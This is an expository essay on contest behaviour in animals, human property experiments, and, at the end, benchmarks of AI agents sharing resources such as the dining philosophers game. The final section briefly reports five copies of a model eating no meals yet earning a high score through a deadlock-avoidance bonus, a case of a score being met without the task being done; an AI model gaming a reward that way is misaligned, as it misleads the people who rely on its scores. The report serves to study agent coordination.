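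Chapin and colleagues recommend letting the same animals fight repeatedly to find out whether individuals follow different rules. Elwood objected that an animal may seem to follow a different rule when it has only made mistakes. In *The point of the triangle and utility of repeated measures*, Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) accepted that mistakes could affect which rule a biologist assigns to an individual, but proposed first testing whether a population varies at all. They acknowledged that the idea still needed evidence.

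More recent studies report different rules in different species. *Electrocommunication signals indicate motivation to compete during dyadic interactions* (2021) reports mutual assessment in an electric fish. Chases were shorter when the winner was larger, and the fish signalled and chased each other throughout the night without either seeming to reach a limit. Because neither gave up, the study can't show what makes a loser leave. *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests* (2025) concludes that banded mongooses, which fight in groups, go by their group's own strength.

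### Does assessment save anything?

In *Game theory models of animal contests*, Leimar (2019) defended the theorists' view. He argued that contests between animals of the same species rarely cause serious injury, largely because contestants gain information and so can often settle with less harm. He said that experimentalists do nearly all the work that follows Taylor and Elwood and that they judge the models charitably, and he offered a modeller's correction.

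In theory, an animal that recognises a much stronger rival can avoid most of the energy use and injury that come with losing, so self-assessment should last only where something makes information about the rival hard to use. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, showed that whether animals use this information depends on how reliable it is and whether gathering it is too demanding for weaker animals.

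But the share of rounds saved is smaller than the share of fights avoided. In the example, contests between animals that follow only their own limits last 13.3 rounds on average. If the weaker animal instead leaves at once whenever the difference between them is greater than 3, and otherwise fights to its limit, this prevents 49% of the fights but saves only 34% of the rounds. The prevented fights would have lasted about 9 rounds on average, compared with 17 for the rest, because an animal that is much weaker than its rival is usually weak and would have reached its own limit early anyway.

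Even a short contest can harm a loser that fights to its limit, since a rival that inflicts injuries may push it to that limit within seconds. Massote and colleagues point out that this harm adds up over a lifetime, because an animal that meets rivals at random will be the weaker one in some of its contests. Biologists mostly measure how long contests last, and they cannot tell from a short duration alone whether the loser reached its limit or left early.

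There is some direct evidence that contests can become shorter when animals get better at dealing with rivals. Piglets that had mixed with another litter before weaning later had shorter contests with unfamiliar pigs. Arnott and Elwood attribute this to better social skills, and the early mixing may have affected more than the pigs' ability to assess each other.

Assessment can also cause fights. Moore and colleagues watched 36 fights in another fig wasp, *Philotrypesis* sp. B, and found that opponents differed more in size than random pairs of males from the same fig. Males seemed to pick out weaker rivals to attack in order to remove them from the competition for later females. Only 6 of the fights were over a female that one of the males was already mating with or cutting free.

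## Why would a rival believe a display of strength?

If animals retreat from stronger rivals, every animal has a reason to look stronger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker used the word "bluff" for a feature, such as a mane or a crest, that makes an animal look larger without helping it in a fight. Bluff can benefit the animal only if the feature takes fewer resources to grow than a body of the size it imitates.

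### Two kinds of bluffer

In their model, the larger rival always wins a fight, and everyone judges size correctly. Animals escalate against smaller rivals, give way to larger ones, and play the usual hawk-dove mixture against equals. With V = 4 and C = 10, equals escalate 40% of the time. Now suppose that a mutant looks one size larger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker's "optimistic" bluffer acts according to the size it appears to be, while the "pessimistic" bluffer acts according to its real size. Their average payoffs are:

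| The rival is really | Non-bluffer | Optimistic bluffer | Pessimistic bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One size smaller** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **The same size** | 1.2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| **One size larger** | 0 | 0.08 | 1.2 |

A rival of the same size mistakes either kind of bluffer for a larger animal and retreats. A larger rival mistakes the bluffer for an equal and escalates 40% of the time. The optimist also escalates 40% of the time against this rival, and it gets hurt whenever both escalate. The pessimist never gets into a fight, because it escalates only against rivals that retreat. Pessimistic bluffers can therefore always spread when C is greater than V.

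Optimistic bluffing spreads less easily when the prize is valuable. With V = 9 and C = 10, equals escalate 90% of the time, and an optimistic bluffer loses about 7.2 on average when it meets a larger rival. The strategy then spreads only if more than about 30% of contests are between equals. If more than a third are, it spreads whatever the values of V and C.

Once every animal has a mane, it no longer gives any of them an advantage, but an animal without one would look small. An ability to see real size despite the mane might then spread. A mutant with this ability gains when it and its rival look equal but are not. It loses when they look unequal but are the same size, because all the other animals settle those contests by appearance. The mutant sometimes attacks a rival that expects it to give way, and sometimes fails to use the advantage of looking larger. In the running example, it gains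 0.8 on average in contests that look equal and loses 1.2 in those that only look unequal.

Maynard Smith and Parker found that, if both situations are equally common, the mutant spreads only when the cost of injury, C, is less than twice the value of the resource, V. This assumes that the mutant gets nothing once it sees that its rival is stronger. If it displayed at that point, as the pessimistic bluffer does, it would sometimes win, and the limit would be three times V. On either assumption, bluff can last, especially where injuries are serious, even though animals could evolve to detect it. Apparent size then settles contests by convention, much as ownership can.

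### Displays that are hard to fake

Some displays, which biologists call indices, depend physically on the quality they reveal. *Honest Signaling* (Hurd, 2010) gives the example of toads. A large toad makes a deeper croak than a small one because of the physics of sound.

In red deer, the best-known case, stags compete for groups of females. Noble notes in *Tough guys don't dance* that the weaker stag usually retreats after a roaring contest or a walk side by side, unless the two are closely matched. Roaring takes a lot of energy, so a stag without stamina can't keep it up. In 1979, Tim Clutton-Brock and Steve Albon played recorded roars to stags, which roared back more often when the recorded roars came at a faster rate. In 2005, David Reby and colleagues altered the resonances of recorded roars to imitate stags of different sizes. Stags paid more attention and roared more when the caller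 sounded larger.

Stags exaggerate their size by pulling down the larynx as they roar, which lengthens the vocal tract and makes them sound bigger. But a stag can pull it down only as far as the breastbone, so a large stag still sounds larger than a small one. Hurd suggests that toads may similarly have exaggerated their croaks as far as their bodies allow.

A display can also be honest because weak animals lose more by making it. In the 1970s, Amotz Zahavi proposed the handicap principle, which holds that a signal is believable if it wastes something only an able animal can spare. Alan Grafen later showed mathematically that this could work. Suppose a display gives any animal a benefit of 4, but takes 3 from a strong animal and 6 from a weak one. Strong animals then gain 1 overall by displaying, while weak ones would lose 2.

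A liar's potential losses matter more than an honest animal's actual losses. Hurd points out that a signal can be honest even if honest animals lose nothing by using it, as long as an animal that exaggerated would lose more than it gained. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction its main argument.

Some threats harm the sender only if the rival attacks. A mantis shrimp that has just moulted is soft and helpless, yet it may spread its claws and drive off an intruder that could beat it. Noble describes a 1995 model by Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons in which the strongest and the weakest animals make such threats. The weakest animals risk serious injury, but they also gain the most if the threat works, because they could not win by fighting.

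### Why a free signal can be honest

In 1985, Magnus Enquist showed that even a signal that costs nothing can reveal strength. Hurd's *Is Signalling of Fighting Ability Costlier for Weaker Individuals?* (1997) sets out the payoffs in full. Two rivals are each equally likely to be strong or weak, and each knows only its own strength. At the same time, each shows one of two signals, A or B. Each then attacks at once, flees, or waits a moment and attacks only if the other has not left.

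Under the honest strategy, strong animals give signal A and weak ones give signal B. Animals that give the same signal attack each other at once. If the signals differ, the weak animal flees, and the strong one waits long enough to let it go.

Suppose that the prize is worth 4 and that a fight between equals costs each of them 1. If a strong animal attacks a weak one, the weak one loses 5 and the strong one 0.5. The payoffs against honest rivals are then:

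| | Rival is strong | Rival is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong, honest** | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Strong, poses as weak and then attacks** | 1 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| **Weak, honest** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Weak, poses as strong** | −5 | 4 | −0.5 |

A weak animal that claims to be strong wins easily against other weak animals, but a strong rival attacks it at once, as it would attack any equal. The bluffer does worse than an honest weak animal if it loses more than 3 in this attack. That threshold is half the value of the prize plus what each animal loses in a fight between equals.

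Enquist's result holds only if a bluffer cannot escape. If it could run away unharmed when a strong rival attacked, it would get 0 instead of −5, and bluffing would average 2. Honest signaling also requires that equals gain from fighting, since otherwise two weak animals would not attack each other. In the running hawk-dove example, where the loser of a fight loses 10, equals lose an average of 5 each over a prize worth 4, so the honest strategy fails.

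Hurd therefore expects such signals in minor disputes. His example is a few seeds at a bird feeder, where the harm from one quick peck can outweigh the value of the seeds. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Hurd (1998), in *Discrete conventional signalling of a continuous variable*, reached a similar conclusion about signals of how much an animal values the prize. These signals should convey only part of that information, and more of it when the prize is small.

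Hurd also found that if one of the two signals carries the same substantial cost for everyone, the weak should be the ones that use it. In the example, a strong animal gains only 0.25 on average by showing its strength instead of posing as weak, so it would stop showing it if the signal cost more than that. A weak animal gains 1 by not bluffing, so it would accept a cost of almost 1 to signal weakness, although above 0.5 it would do better to stay out of the contest. Hurd's result reverses the handicap principle, which requires the display to cost the weak more than the strong.

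### Does honesty evolve?

Noble tested the idea by simulating animals that could see a rival move towards attack or retreat but could not see its strength. After 5,000 generations, strong animals nearly always advanced at once, and weak ones sometimes did too, apparently as a bluff. All-out fights were about as common as they were among simulated animals that could not see their rivals move. When Noble let the animals see each other's real strength, all-out fights became rare.

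Noble concluded that his simulation did not support Enquist and Hurd. But in that simulation, two equals that fought to the end each lost about 200 over a prize worth 100, and Enquist's honest strategy would not be expected to last under those conditions.

Other simulations have used Enquist's game itself, with conflicting results. In some, no signalling evolved when populations began with random behaviour. Számadó (2017), in *When honesty and cheating pay off*, found that honest signalling and mixtures of honest and dishonest animals evolved readily, but more easily when the population began with a few strategies than with a random mixture. An honest convention can therefore be stable but hard to reach.

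Honest animals and bluffers can coexist because bluffing works best when it is rare. If a weak animal lost 2.5 instead of 5 when a strong rival attacked, the first bluffer would average 0.75, compared with 0.5 for an honest weak animal. As bluffers spread, they would meet fewer weak rivals that believed them. Hurd compares a partly honest signal to a $20 bill in a city where 5% of such bills are counterfeit. People would still accept the bill, but they would value it at $19.

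### Badges of status

A badge of status is a marking, such as a patch of dark feathers, that rivals treat as a sign of fighting ability. Badges usually take few resources to produce, so Enquist's explanation seems to fit them well. It predicts that strong rivals will attack and harm an animal with a false badge.

In the 1970s, Sievert Rohwer tested whether a false signal of strength would work in Harris's sparrows, whose dominant birds have more black on the head and throat. He dyed low-ranking birds to look dominant. They did not rise in rank, and the truly dominant birds attacked them persistently. In a later experiment, birds that received both dye and testosterone did rise, so a false badge was not enough without matching behaviour.

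Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported in 2004 that female paper wasps whose black facial markings were more broken up tended to dominate strangers. When they painted wasps' faces and staged contests, losers whose markings had been altered received much more aggression from the winners than losers whose paint left the pattern unchanged.

These findings have not held up everywhere. In 2008, Rita Cervo and colleagues found no sign that the markings work as badges in Italy, where the same wasp is native, and in 2011 Jonathan Green and Jeremy Field had a similar result in Spain. The populations may differ, since a convention can exist in one place and not in another, or the original effect may have been weaker than it seemed.

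The black bib of the male house sparrow was the textbook example of a badge of status. In 2018, Alfredo Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues combined published and unpublished data on bib size and dominance. The average relationship was small and uncertain, and they found signs that it was overstated in the published studies.

Displays may also reveal how willing an animal is to fight. In staged cricket fights, heavier males won only about 70% of the time, even when they were much heavier (Hofmann and Schildberger, 2001, *Assessment of strength and willingness to fight during aggressive encounters in crickets*). Males begin by lashing each other with their antennae, and fights escalated only if both did so rapidly. When Hofmann and Schildberger removed the antennae, proper fights did not occur, and in more than half of the pairs at least one male began to court the other.

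Hofmann and Schildberger also blinded some crickets with black paint. Some contests between sighted males end when the males spread their jaws at each other, but few of the blinded males' contests did. Hofmann and Schildberger suggest that the antennae convey willingness to fight and the jaws convey strength, although removing the antennae may also have stopped males from recognising each other as males.

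In *Communication By Agonistic Displays*, Paton and Caryl found no consistent evidence that rivals could predict from a great skua's display what the bird, a large seabird, would do next. Theory predicts this for a war of attrition, because an animal that revealed how long it was prepared to wait would let its rival win by waiting slightly longer.

### Why would the weak take part?

Display contests reveal weakness as well as strength. In Enquist's game, a weak animal benefits from signalling its weakness because strong rivals then give it time to leave. Maynard Smith and Parker similarly thought that small animals might do better with unmistakably small horns, which would keep them out of fights with stronger rivals.

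The weak do not always benefit from being recognised. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap built a hawk-dove model in which animals know their own strength and can spend effort on finding out their rival's. An animal can assess its rival by silently looking, which reveals nothing about itself, or in a tug of war, where both animals learn about each other. The model leaves out bluffing, so an animal can hide its strength but not fake it.

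Suppose the prize is worth 4 and each side loses 1 by fighting, even if it wins. A weak animal that fights another weak one gets 1 on average, but it gets 4 if the rival mistakes it for a strong animal and leaves. A strong animal wants to be recognised, because it gets 4 if a weak rival leaves but only 3 if the rival mistakes it for weak and fights. The weak animal also wants to recognise strong rivals, since leaving saves it the 1 it would lose in a fight. A weak animal may therefore lose more than it gains from an exchange that informs both sides.

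What animals should do depends on how costly fighting is:

- **Fights are cheap relative to the prize.** Strong animals fight everyone, and weak ones fight rivals they believe to be weak. Weak animals need information about their rivals but mostly lose by revealing their own strength, so they should join an exchange only if it is a very cheap way to learn.
- **Fights are expensive.** Weak animals always give way, so they have little use for information. Strong animals use it to avoid fighting each other. An exchange that informs both sides then makes assessment more worthwhile, because each rival benefits from the other's effort.
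- **Weak animals always leave and strong ones always fight.** This is stable at some intermediate costs. Information would not change what anyone does, so animals should not pay for it, however cheap it is.

Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap use the conflict over information to reinterpret two observations. In the cichlid *Nannacara anomala*, the smaller fish made fewer of the displays that give accurate information about strength. In some other species, small animals are unusually aggressive, a pattern called the Napoleon effect. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap suggest that a small animal may escalate quickly so that its rival must decide before it can judge the difference between them. Both observations have other possible explanations. For example, a smaller fish may display less because it tires sooner. Raising the value of the prize would be a better test, because it should make weak animals hide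 their strength more.

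## Do people respect possession without being told to?

People mostly leave each other's things alone, but laws against theft make it hard to tell whether they respect possession itself or fear punishment. Economists therefore study games that have no police, courts or instructions about property, and pay participants according to how well they do.

DeScioli and Wilson (2011), in *The Territorial Foundations of Human Property*, put people in a situation close to that of territorial animals. Each participant controlled a figure in a virtual landscape and could collect electronic food worth cash. Players could not talk. When two wanted the same food, their figures could only damage each other, smile or leave.

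When food grew in patches, the player who arrived first was more likely to win. When food was spread evenly, arriving first made no such difference. Costly fights were rare under those conditions, so players had little need for a rule to prevent them. This fits Hume's view that people need rules of property only when goods are scarce. Grafen's argument might suggest the opposite, since a rich patch gives a newcomer more reason to fight. But a player who gave up one patch could look for another, which a desperate floater can't do.

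As in many of the animal experiments, the result shows who won but not why. Newcomers may have given way to whoever was there first, or players who were already feeding may have defended harder.

### Possession against a coloured label

In the hawk-dove game, any difference that both rivals can see should settle a contest as well as possession does. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, tested this with 474 participants, mostly university students, in a Rome laboratory. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six, paired at random within their group each round. The instructions called the two choices A and B and never mentioned property, possession, owners or intruders.

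The prize in each round was 50 tokens, worth one euro. A Hawk that met a Dove got all 50. Two Hawks lost 25 each, and two Doves got 15 each, because sharing cost each of them 10. If players could not tell each other apart, the stable mixture would be Hawk 58% of the time, for an average of 6.25 tokens per round (the paper gives 7.5). If they followed a rule under which one played Hawk and the other Dove in every round, they would average 25.

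The experiment's five versions differed in how they set one player apart from the other before each round. In one, the computer gave the 50 tokens to one player at random. In two others, the tokens went to the winner of a contest, which was either a dull task of moving sliders on a screen or a hunt for a code hidden behind one of 25 squares. In the last two, nobody got the tokens in advance. Players only got a colour, red or blue, either at random or according to who won the hunt. The random colours followed a 2002 experiment by Shaun Hargreaves Heap and Yanis Varoufakis.

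The rates below are approximate because they are converted from the paper's regression estimates. The last column also assumes that the two players chose independently.

| What set one player apart | That player chose Hawk | The other chose Hawk | That player won unopposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tokens, won by working** | 73% | 32% | 50% |
| **Tokens, won in a treasure hunt** | 67% | 42% | 39% |
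| **Colour, won in a treasure hunt** | 61% | 31% | 42% |
| **Tokens, by chance** | 57% | 36% | 37% |
| **Colour, by chance** | 54% | 52% | 26% |

Colours were assigned by chance and gave neither side a natural claim to the tokens, so Fabbri and colleagues counted as the "possessor" whichever colour's players had more often got their way in a group's first ten rounds. Although this made a convention easier to find, only one of the 15 groups showed a clear one. The experiment's 30 rounds may be too few for a meaningless label to become a rule, and an earlier hawk-dove experiment ran for 70.

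Possession worked better than a random colour, but much of the advantage came from having earned it. Players who got the tokens by chance won unopposed somewhat more often than players with a random colour. Fabbri and colleagues did not report this difference as significant, but opponents did play Hawk significantly less often against the players with tokens. A colour won in the treasure hunt worked about as well as tokens won in the same hunt, even though the winner held nothing. Players seem to have responded to who had won the hunt as well as to who had the tokens.

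Even the most effective version left much of the waste. By the same estimates, both players chose Hawk in about 23% of rounds when one had worked for the tokens, and in 28% when they had only random colours. The average payoff would have been about 12 tokens with earned possession and 9 with random colours, still far below the 25 they would have averaged if players had always respected possession.

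Fabbri and colleagues also looked for the opposite rule, under which the possessor gives way, but possession led groups only towards the Bourgeois rule. If each group had invented its own rule during the game, about half should have settled on the opposite one, and ten groups choosing at random would all favour the possessor only about once in a thousand times. Participants therefore probably arrived with some idea of who should win. The tokens were worth the same to both players and neither had an advantage in fighting, so the usual explanations from animal contests don't apply.

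### When taking costs the thief nothing

In the hawk-dove game, an intruder retreats because the owner will fight. Economists at Chapman University in California removed this deterrent by designing virtual worlds in which anyone could take things from anyone else without penalty.

In the first of these, *Exchange, Theft, and the Social Formation of Property* (Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, 2010), each of eight players had a field, which produced red and blue goods, and a house, where the goods turned into cash at the end of each period. Working alone, one type of player could earn 30 cents per period and the other 26. If they specialised and traded, they could earn 90 and 80 cents. The instructions did not tell players that they could move goods to and from each other's houses and fields, so they had to discover trade and theft for themselves. They could discuss both in a chat room.

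Only some groups established property. Kimbrough and colleagues found that the successful groups organised themselves, understood what they could gain from trade, persuaded their members that everyone would do better without theft, and then kept to that agreement. Outcomes were worse on average when players also had private ways to protect their goods, so defence seems to have worked less well than agreement.

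Players sometimes agreed on rules that differed from the ones they knew from home. In the original experiment, players began in pairs, which later merged into groups of four and then eight. Kimbrough (2010), in *Learning to respect property by refashioning theft into trade*, put all eight together from the start, and in five of six sessions the players developed a convention of "mutual taking". As one player put it, the fields were fair game, but nobody could take anything from a house. Players could then trade by taking what they needed from each other's fields.

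Kimbrough had tried to predict the outcome with software agents tuned to reproduce how people behaved when their property was secure. When theft was possible, the agents' behaviour did not match people's, because mutual taking was not among their options. Once he made it available, they adopted it and matched the human results again. So people had invented a convention that the simulation lacked, and it was useful enough for simple learners to adopt.

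For another game, *The Ecological and Civil Mainsprings of Property* (Wilson, Jaworski and colleagues, 2012) drew on the history of whaling. Whalers who hunted slow right whales in the North Atlantic followed a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish", under which a whale belonged to a boat as long as the boat's harpoon line held it. American whalers who later hunted sperm whales, which dive and fight, instead followed "iron holds the whale", under which a whale belonged to whoever had first put a marked harpoon in it, even if the line was no longer attached to the boat.

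In one experiment, six players moved around a virtual sea and threw lines at drifting circles. If two players caught the same circle, each got only a quarter of its value, so half was lost. The players readily adopted one ownership rule when circles were slow and easy to catch. They did not reliably adopt a second rule when circles were fast and hard to catch, although they could buy coloured lines that marked who had struck first.

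*Further Towards a Theory of the Emergence of Property* (Wilson 2015) attributes the difference to emotion. As Adam Smith observed, losing something you hold hurts more than losing something you only expected to get, so others sympathise more readily with the victim and are more likely to support a rule. The payoffs suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the first player had much less to complain about on hard circles. Each throw at a $1 circle had a 75% chance of catching it if it was easy and a 25% chance if it was hard. If each line succeeds or fails independently, a second player's line reduces the first player's expected earnings from 75 cents to 33 on an easy circle, but only from 25 cents to 20 on a hard one.

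### What the players brought with them

These experiments can't show how people without any notion of property would behave. Wilson accepts that his participants came from a world where property is secure, and that the experimenters gave them a field and a house. He argues that the experiments can still show how strangers apply their sense of right and wrong to a situation they have never faced.

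The chat logs show that players quickly applied the idea of stealing. Across 60 sessions with 480 participants in four experiments, players typed about 175,000 words, and Wilson counted 397 uses of "steal" and its other forms. That is about 50 times the rate in a large collection of contemporary American English. The instructions contained nothing about theft, and players decided for themselves that it was stealing to drag someone else's coloured squares across a screen or to throw a line at a circle that another player had already hooked.

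Players did not use the word "steal" for everything that others might resent. Wilson describes an experiment with Joy Buchanan in which players could resell a good that someone else had produced, but the producer could still use it. In 5,183 words of chat from a version without any enforcement, nobody used "steal" or a related word. At the rate in the other experiments, there would have been about 12 uses. The players seem to have brought with them an idea of theft that included losing a thing but not being copied.

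In *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange* (Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues, 2018), players could give resources to others or try to take them, and a victim could resist at a loss to both sides. Many players began by trying to take, but over time they shifted to giving voluntarily and receiving in return, which the instructions had not suggested. They evidently knew what theft was when they arrived, but had to learn during the game that they did better by avoiding it.

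Players' experience in the laboratory also affected how they behaved later in the experiment. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson, in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange*, gave groups of players different histories before they could trade with a distant village. Players whose property rights had not been enforced were worse at building the relationships this trade required. If an hour or so of this can change how strangers deal with each other, a lifetime of secure possession presumably can too.

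Players also enforced their rules. In one session of the whaling game, a player broke an agreement and boasted about it. The others agreed to steal only from that player, and they kept to this. In a trading session, however, one player kept taking goods despite repeated pleas, and the rest could do little to stop it. Owners in Yee's model deter thieves on their own, but they can't when taking is free, so the group has to persuade or punish.

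### Possession and ownership

Possession is holding a thing, and ownership is possession that others respect. The difference is clearest when the holder is away. When Davies removed a speckled wood butterfly from its sunspot, a newcomer took the spot within minutes. But a person who leaves the room still owns the coat they left on a chair. The hawk-dove game can't explain why others leave the coat there, because its owner isn't present to fight for it.

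People respect possession to some extent even when they have nothing to fear from the holder. Fabbri and colleagues point to experiments in which one participant decides how much to take from another, who can't respond. Many take less than they could.

According to studies that Fabbri and colleagues cite, young children fight hard to keep an object they hold, but they also recognise other people's claims to the objects those people hold. Fabbri and colleagues take this as a sign that respect for property is partly innate, since small children know nothing about the law. But small children hear "that's hers" from adults many times before they take part in a study, so their ignorance of the law doesn't rule out learning.

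In 2019, Patricia Kanngiesser, Federico Rossano and colleagues compared children with other apes in a paper titled *Children, but not great apes, respect ownership*. In another paper that year, they examined children's respect for ownership across diverse societies. If children share a tendency under very different laws, it can't come from any one legal system, although it could come from customs about other people's things that all of these societies may share.

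The result for apes need not conflict with Kummer's finding that hamadryas baboons, which are monkeys, left a female with the male who had met her first, because that male was present and could fight. An animal may give way to a rival that is ready to defend something and still take whatever nobody is defending. Such an animal respects possession but not ownership. Wilson (2018), in *The Meaning of Property in Things*, goes further and calls property a universal and uniquely human custom.

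### Evolved tendency, learned custom or law?

The economist Herbert Gintis proposed in 2007 that respect for possession comes from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once you have it. As Fabbri and colleagues summarise his model, losing a thing hurts its holder more than gaining it pleases an intruder, so the holder puts more effort into the contest.

This could also explain why people don't settle on the opposite rule. In the running example, suppose that giving up the resource felt like a loss of 12 to its owner instead of 4. Fighting a determined intruder would then be worth +1 to the owner compared with leaving, instead of −3, so the opposite rule would no longer hold. An intruder would still have good reason to retreat.

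For the endowment effect to do this in the Rome experiment, players would have had to value the 50 tokens they held at more than 100. A weaker effect could still have made groups more likely to settle on the usual rule. But Gintis describes an effect that comes from holding a thing, and players respected possession much less when the holders had received their tokens by chance than when they had worked for them.

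Eswaran and Neary's model fits this better. In it, evolution shapes preferences so that people value a thing more if they possess it or have produced it, and they defend it harder than others try to take it. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Locke, who held that a person gains a claim to a thing by working on it. The earned colours in Rome are a problem for both models, because opponents gave way to winners who had neither held nor produced the tokens.

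Boyer (2022), in *Ownership psychology as a cognitive adaptation*, argues that people's intuitions about ownership come from two mechanisms. One handles competition for resources and exists in many species. The other handles cooperation that benefits everyone involved, such as sharing and trade. Together they respond to cues and produce the sense that "this is hers". Boyer applies this to cases that would be hard to explain with a theory of legal property, such as whether people own their seat on a bus or their place in a queue.

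Boyer's division into two mechanisms fits the experiments fairly well. DeScioli and Wilson's silent figures could only fight, smile or leave, and arriving first helped them when fights were damaging, much as it helps a butterfly or a lizard. Players in the trading games did not risk a fight, and their rules depended on talk and on what they could gain from each other. Apes that gave way to a determined holder but took from an absent owner would have the first mechanism without the second. But two mechanisms can be made to fit more results than one, so Boyer's account needs to predict when each should prevail.

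Hodgson (2015), in *Much of the 'economics of property rights' devalues property and legal rights*, thinks that much of this research is not about property. In his terms, possession is control of a thing, while property consists of rights that a legitimate legal authority has granted. He accepts that a possessive instinct may have evolved, but thinks it explains only possession. Selling a house involves at least three parties: the buyer, the seller and the state, which has to recognise that the buyer now has the seller's rights. A tenant controls the house but can't sell it, and the owner can use it to secure a loan without living there.

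Hodgson argues that mere control is not a right, though he acknowledges that this could be a dispute about words. He thinks that calling possession "economic property rights" and property "legal property rights" hides important motives, even if the change in terms might seem minor. People obey the law partly because they regard it as moral or legitimate, not only because they weigh the consequences of disobeying. He also argues that custom works through shared understandings in small communities and can't support a large, complex society by itself.

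Wilson agrees that property is moral, but he puts morality before the formal rule. In his view, people resent having things snatched from them, sympathise with others who suffer it, and make a rule when they disagree about a particular case. His example is *Pierson v. Post*, an American case of 1805 about a fox that one man was chasing when another killed it. The court decided that pursuit alone did not make the fox Post's. Wilson's players had the same argument over a circle, without a judge. Their games support him by showing that groups of six or eight strangers can make rules without a state, but Hodgson also expects custom to work in communities this small.

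A field experiment in rural Benin tested whether law changes people's respect for property as well as their fear of punishment. The introduction of formal property rights had been randomised, so its effect could be separated from other differences between places. Ten years later, Fabbri et al. (2024) had participants play a game in which they could take from someone else. The researchers conclude that formal rights made people respect strangers' property more, regardless of enforcement.

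Ten years of legal change therefore altered how people treated others' property in a game where the law played no part. An evolved tendency may still underlie the behaviour, but a fixed instinct can't explain why people who had lived with formal rights behaved differently from those who had not. The effect also appeared between strangers, who have no shared custom to rely on.

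## Can ownership rules keep AI agents from clashing over a resource?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, chooses actions such as running code or sending a request to another computer. Developers now run teams of agents on the same machines, where the agents need the same processors, files and network capacity. The agents in a team are often copies of one model, so they tend to make the same choice.

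### Why copies need something to tell them apart

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives the example of two robots that start midway between two charging bays. Each has to go left or right, and both can recharge only if they choose different bays. If the robots are identical, see the same thing and decide at the same moment, any reasoning that sends one left sends the other left too, so improving the reasoning they share doesn't help.

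In the running hawk-dove example, two perfect copies would average −3 each if they escalated and 2 each if they displayed. But the average of 2 assumes that one of them ends up with the resource, and if both step back, it may go unused.

AI agents can use chance to avoid clashing over a resource. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which each agent draws a string of random bits and shows it to the others, and the strings determine the agents' order. If five agents draw ten bits each, the chance that any two strings match is about 1%. The agents don't need the draw if they can all see who arrived first.

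Language models' answers usually vary a little at random, but this doesn't reliably lead copies of a model to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies tended to converge on the same action, which helped in games that reward matching and hurt in games where the players have to differ. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help, since it gave neither a reason to go first. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports that identical agents picked the same target, or the same station in a cooking game. When each agent tried to predict the other, it only reproduced its own uncertainty. Agents did better when they worked out a division of labour from the scene.

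### Five agents and five forks

The dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed in 1965, shows what can go wrong. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can get a second one. Unless somebody puts a fork down, they are stuck in what programmers call a deadlock.

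In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had five copies of the same model play the dining philosophers problem. When the copies acted at the same time and could not communicate, they deadlocked in 25% of episodes with GPT-5.2, 55% with Claude Opus 4.5, 70% with Grok 4.1, 77% with Llama 4 Maverick and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents that moved at random deadlocked in 13%. With only 20 or 30 episodes per model, the difference between GPT-5.2 and random play could be luck, but the other models clearly deadlocked more often than the random agents.

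Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several remedies on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was an added instruction that philosophers in even-numbered seats take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats take the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one who misses it is left with none, so the five can't all end up holding one fork each. The agents never deadlocked in 20 episodes with this rule. They also never deadlocked when instructed to wait a turn or two at random, but the group ate less than half as many meals. Three rounds of messages before each move also worked, while a single round barely helped, with deadlock in 87% of episodes.

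A seat number is a nearly pure uncorrelated asymmetry, because it doesn't affect how hungry a philosopher is or how well it grabs forks. It still determines who reaches for which fork. The agents got the rule for using seat numbers from their instructions, so the experiment shows that they can follow an arbitrary rule, but not whether they would invent one.

The forks also show a limit of ownership rules. The deadlock lasts because nobody in this game can take a fork from somebody who holds it. A rule that holders keep what they have can settle a dispute over one thing. But when agents need two things and hold one each, they also need a rule about the order in which they take things, or about when they have to give something back.

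Agents that avoid a clash can also fail to use the resource. When the philosophers moved one at a time, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of episodes, mostly because its copies kept waiting. In Hasan and BusiReddyGari's *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026), five copies of another model ate no meals but earned a high average score, which included a bonus for avoiding deadlock.

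### Worse than tossing a coin?

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that had no seat numbers. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to request one unit of a resource, and the system could supply only one or two units. The agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were. They saw how many agents had made requests in recent rounds and how their own choices had turned out. An agent won a point if it requested a unit and there was enough for everyone who had asked, or if it held back and there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point.

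With four agents and two units, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would have done so in 31.25%. Mori and Johnson caution that other things varied between the runs, so model size may not explain the difference.

The coin is a demanding standard because the scoring gives agents a reason to request more than half the time. If the other three toss coins, an agent wins 50% of the time by requesting and 12.5% of the time by holding back. The two choices are equally good only when everyone requests about 65% of the time, which overloads the system in about 57% of rounds. Mori and Johnson do not make this calculation, since they chose the coin as a standard for the system's safety, not for each agent's payoff. The calculation suggests that the smaller models did about as well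 as self-interested players who choose independently, and that only the larger ones did much worse.

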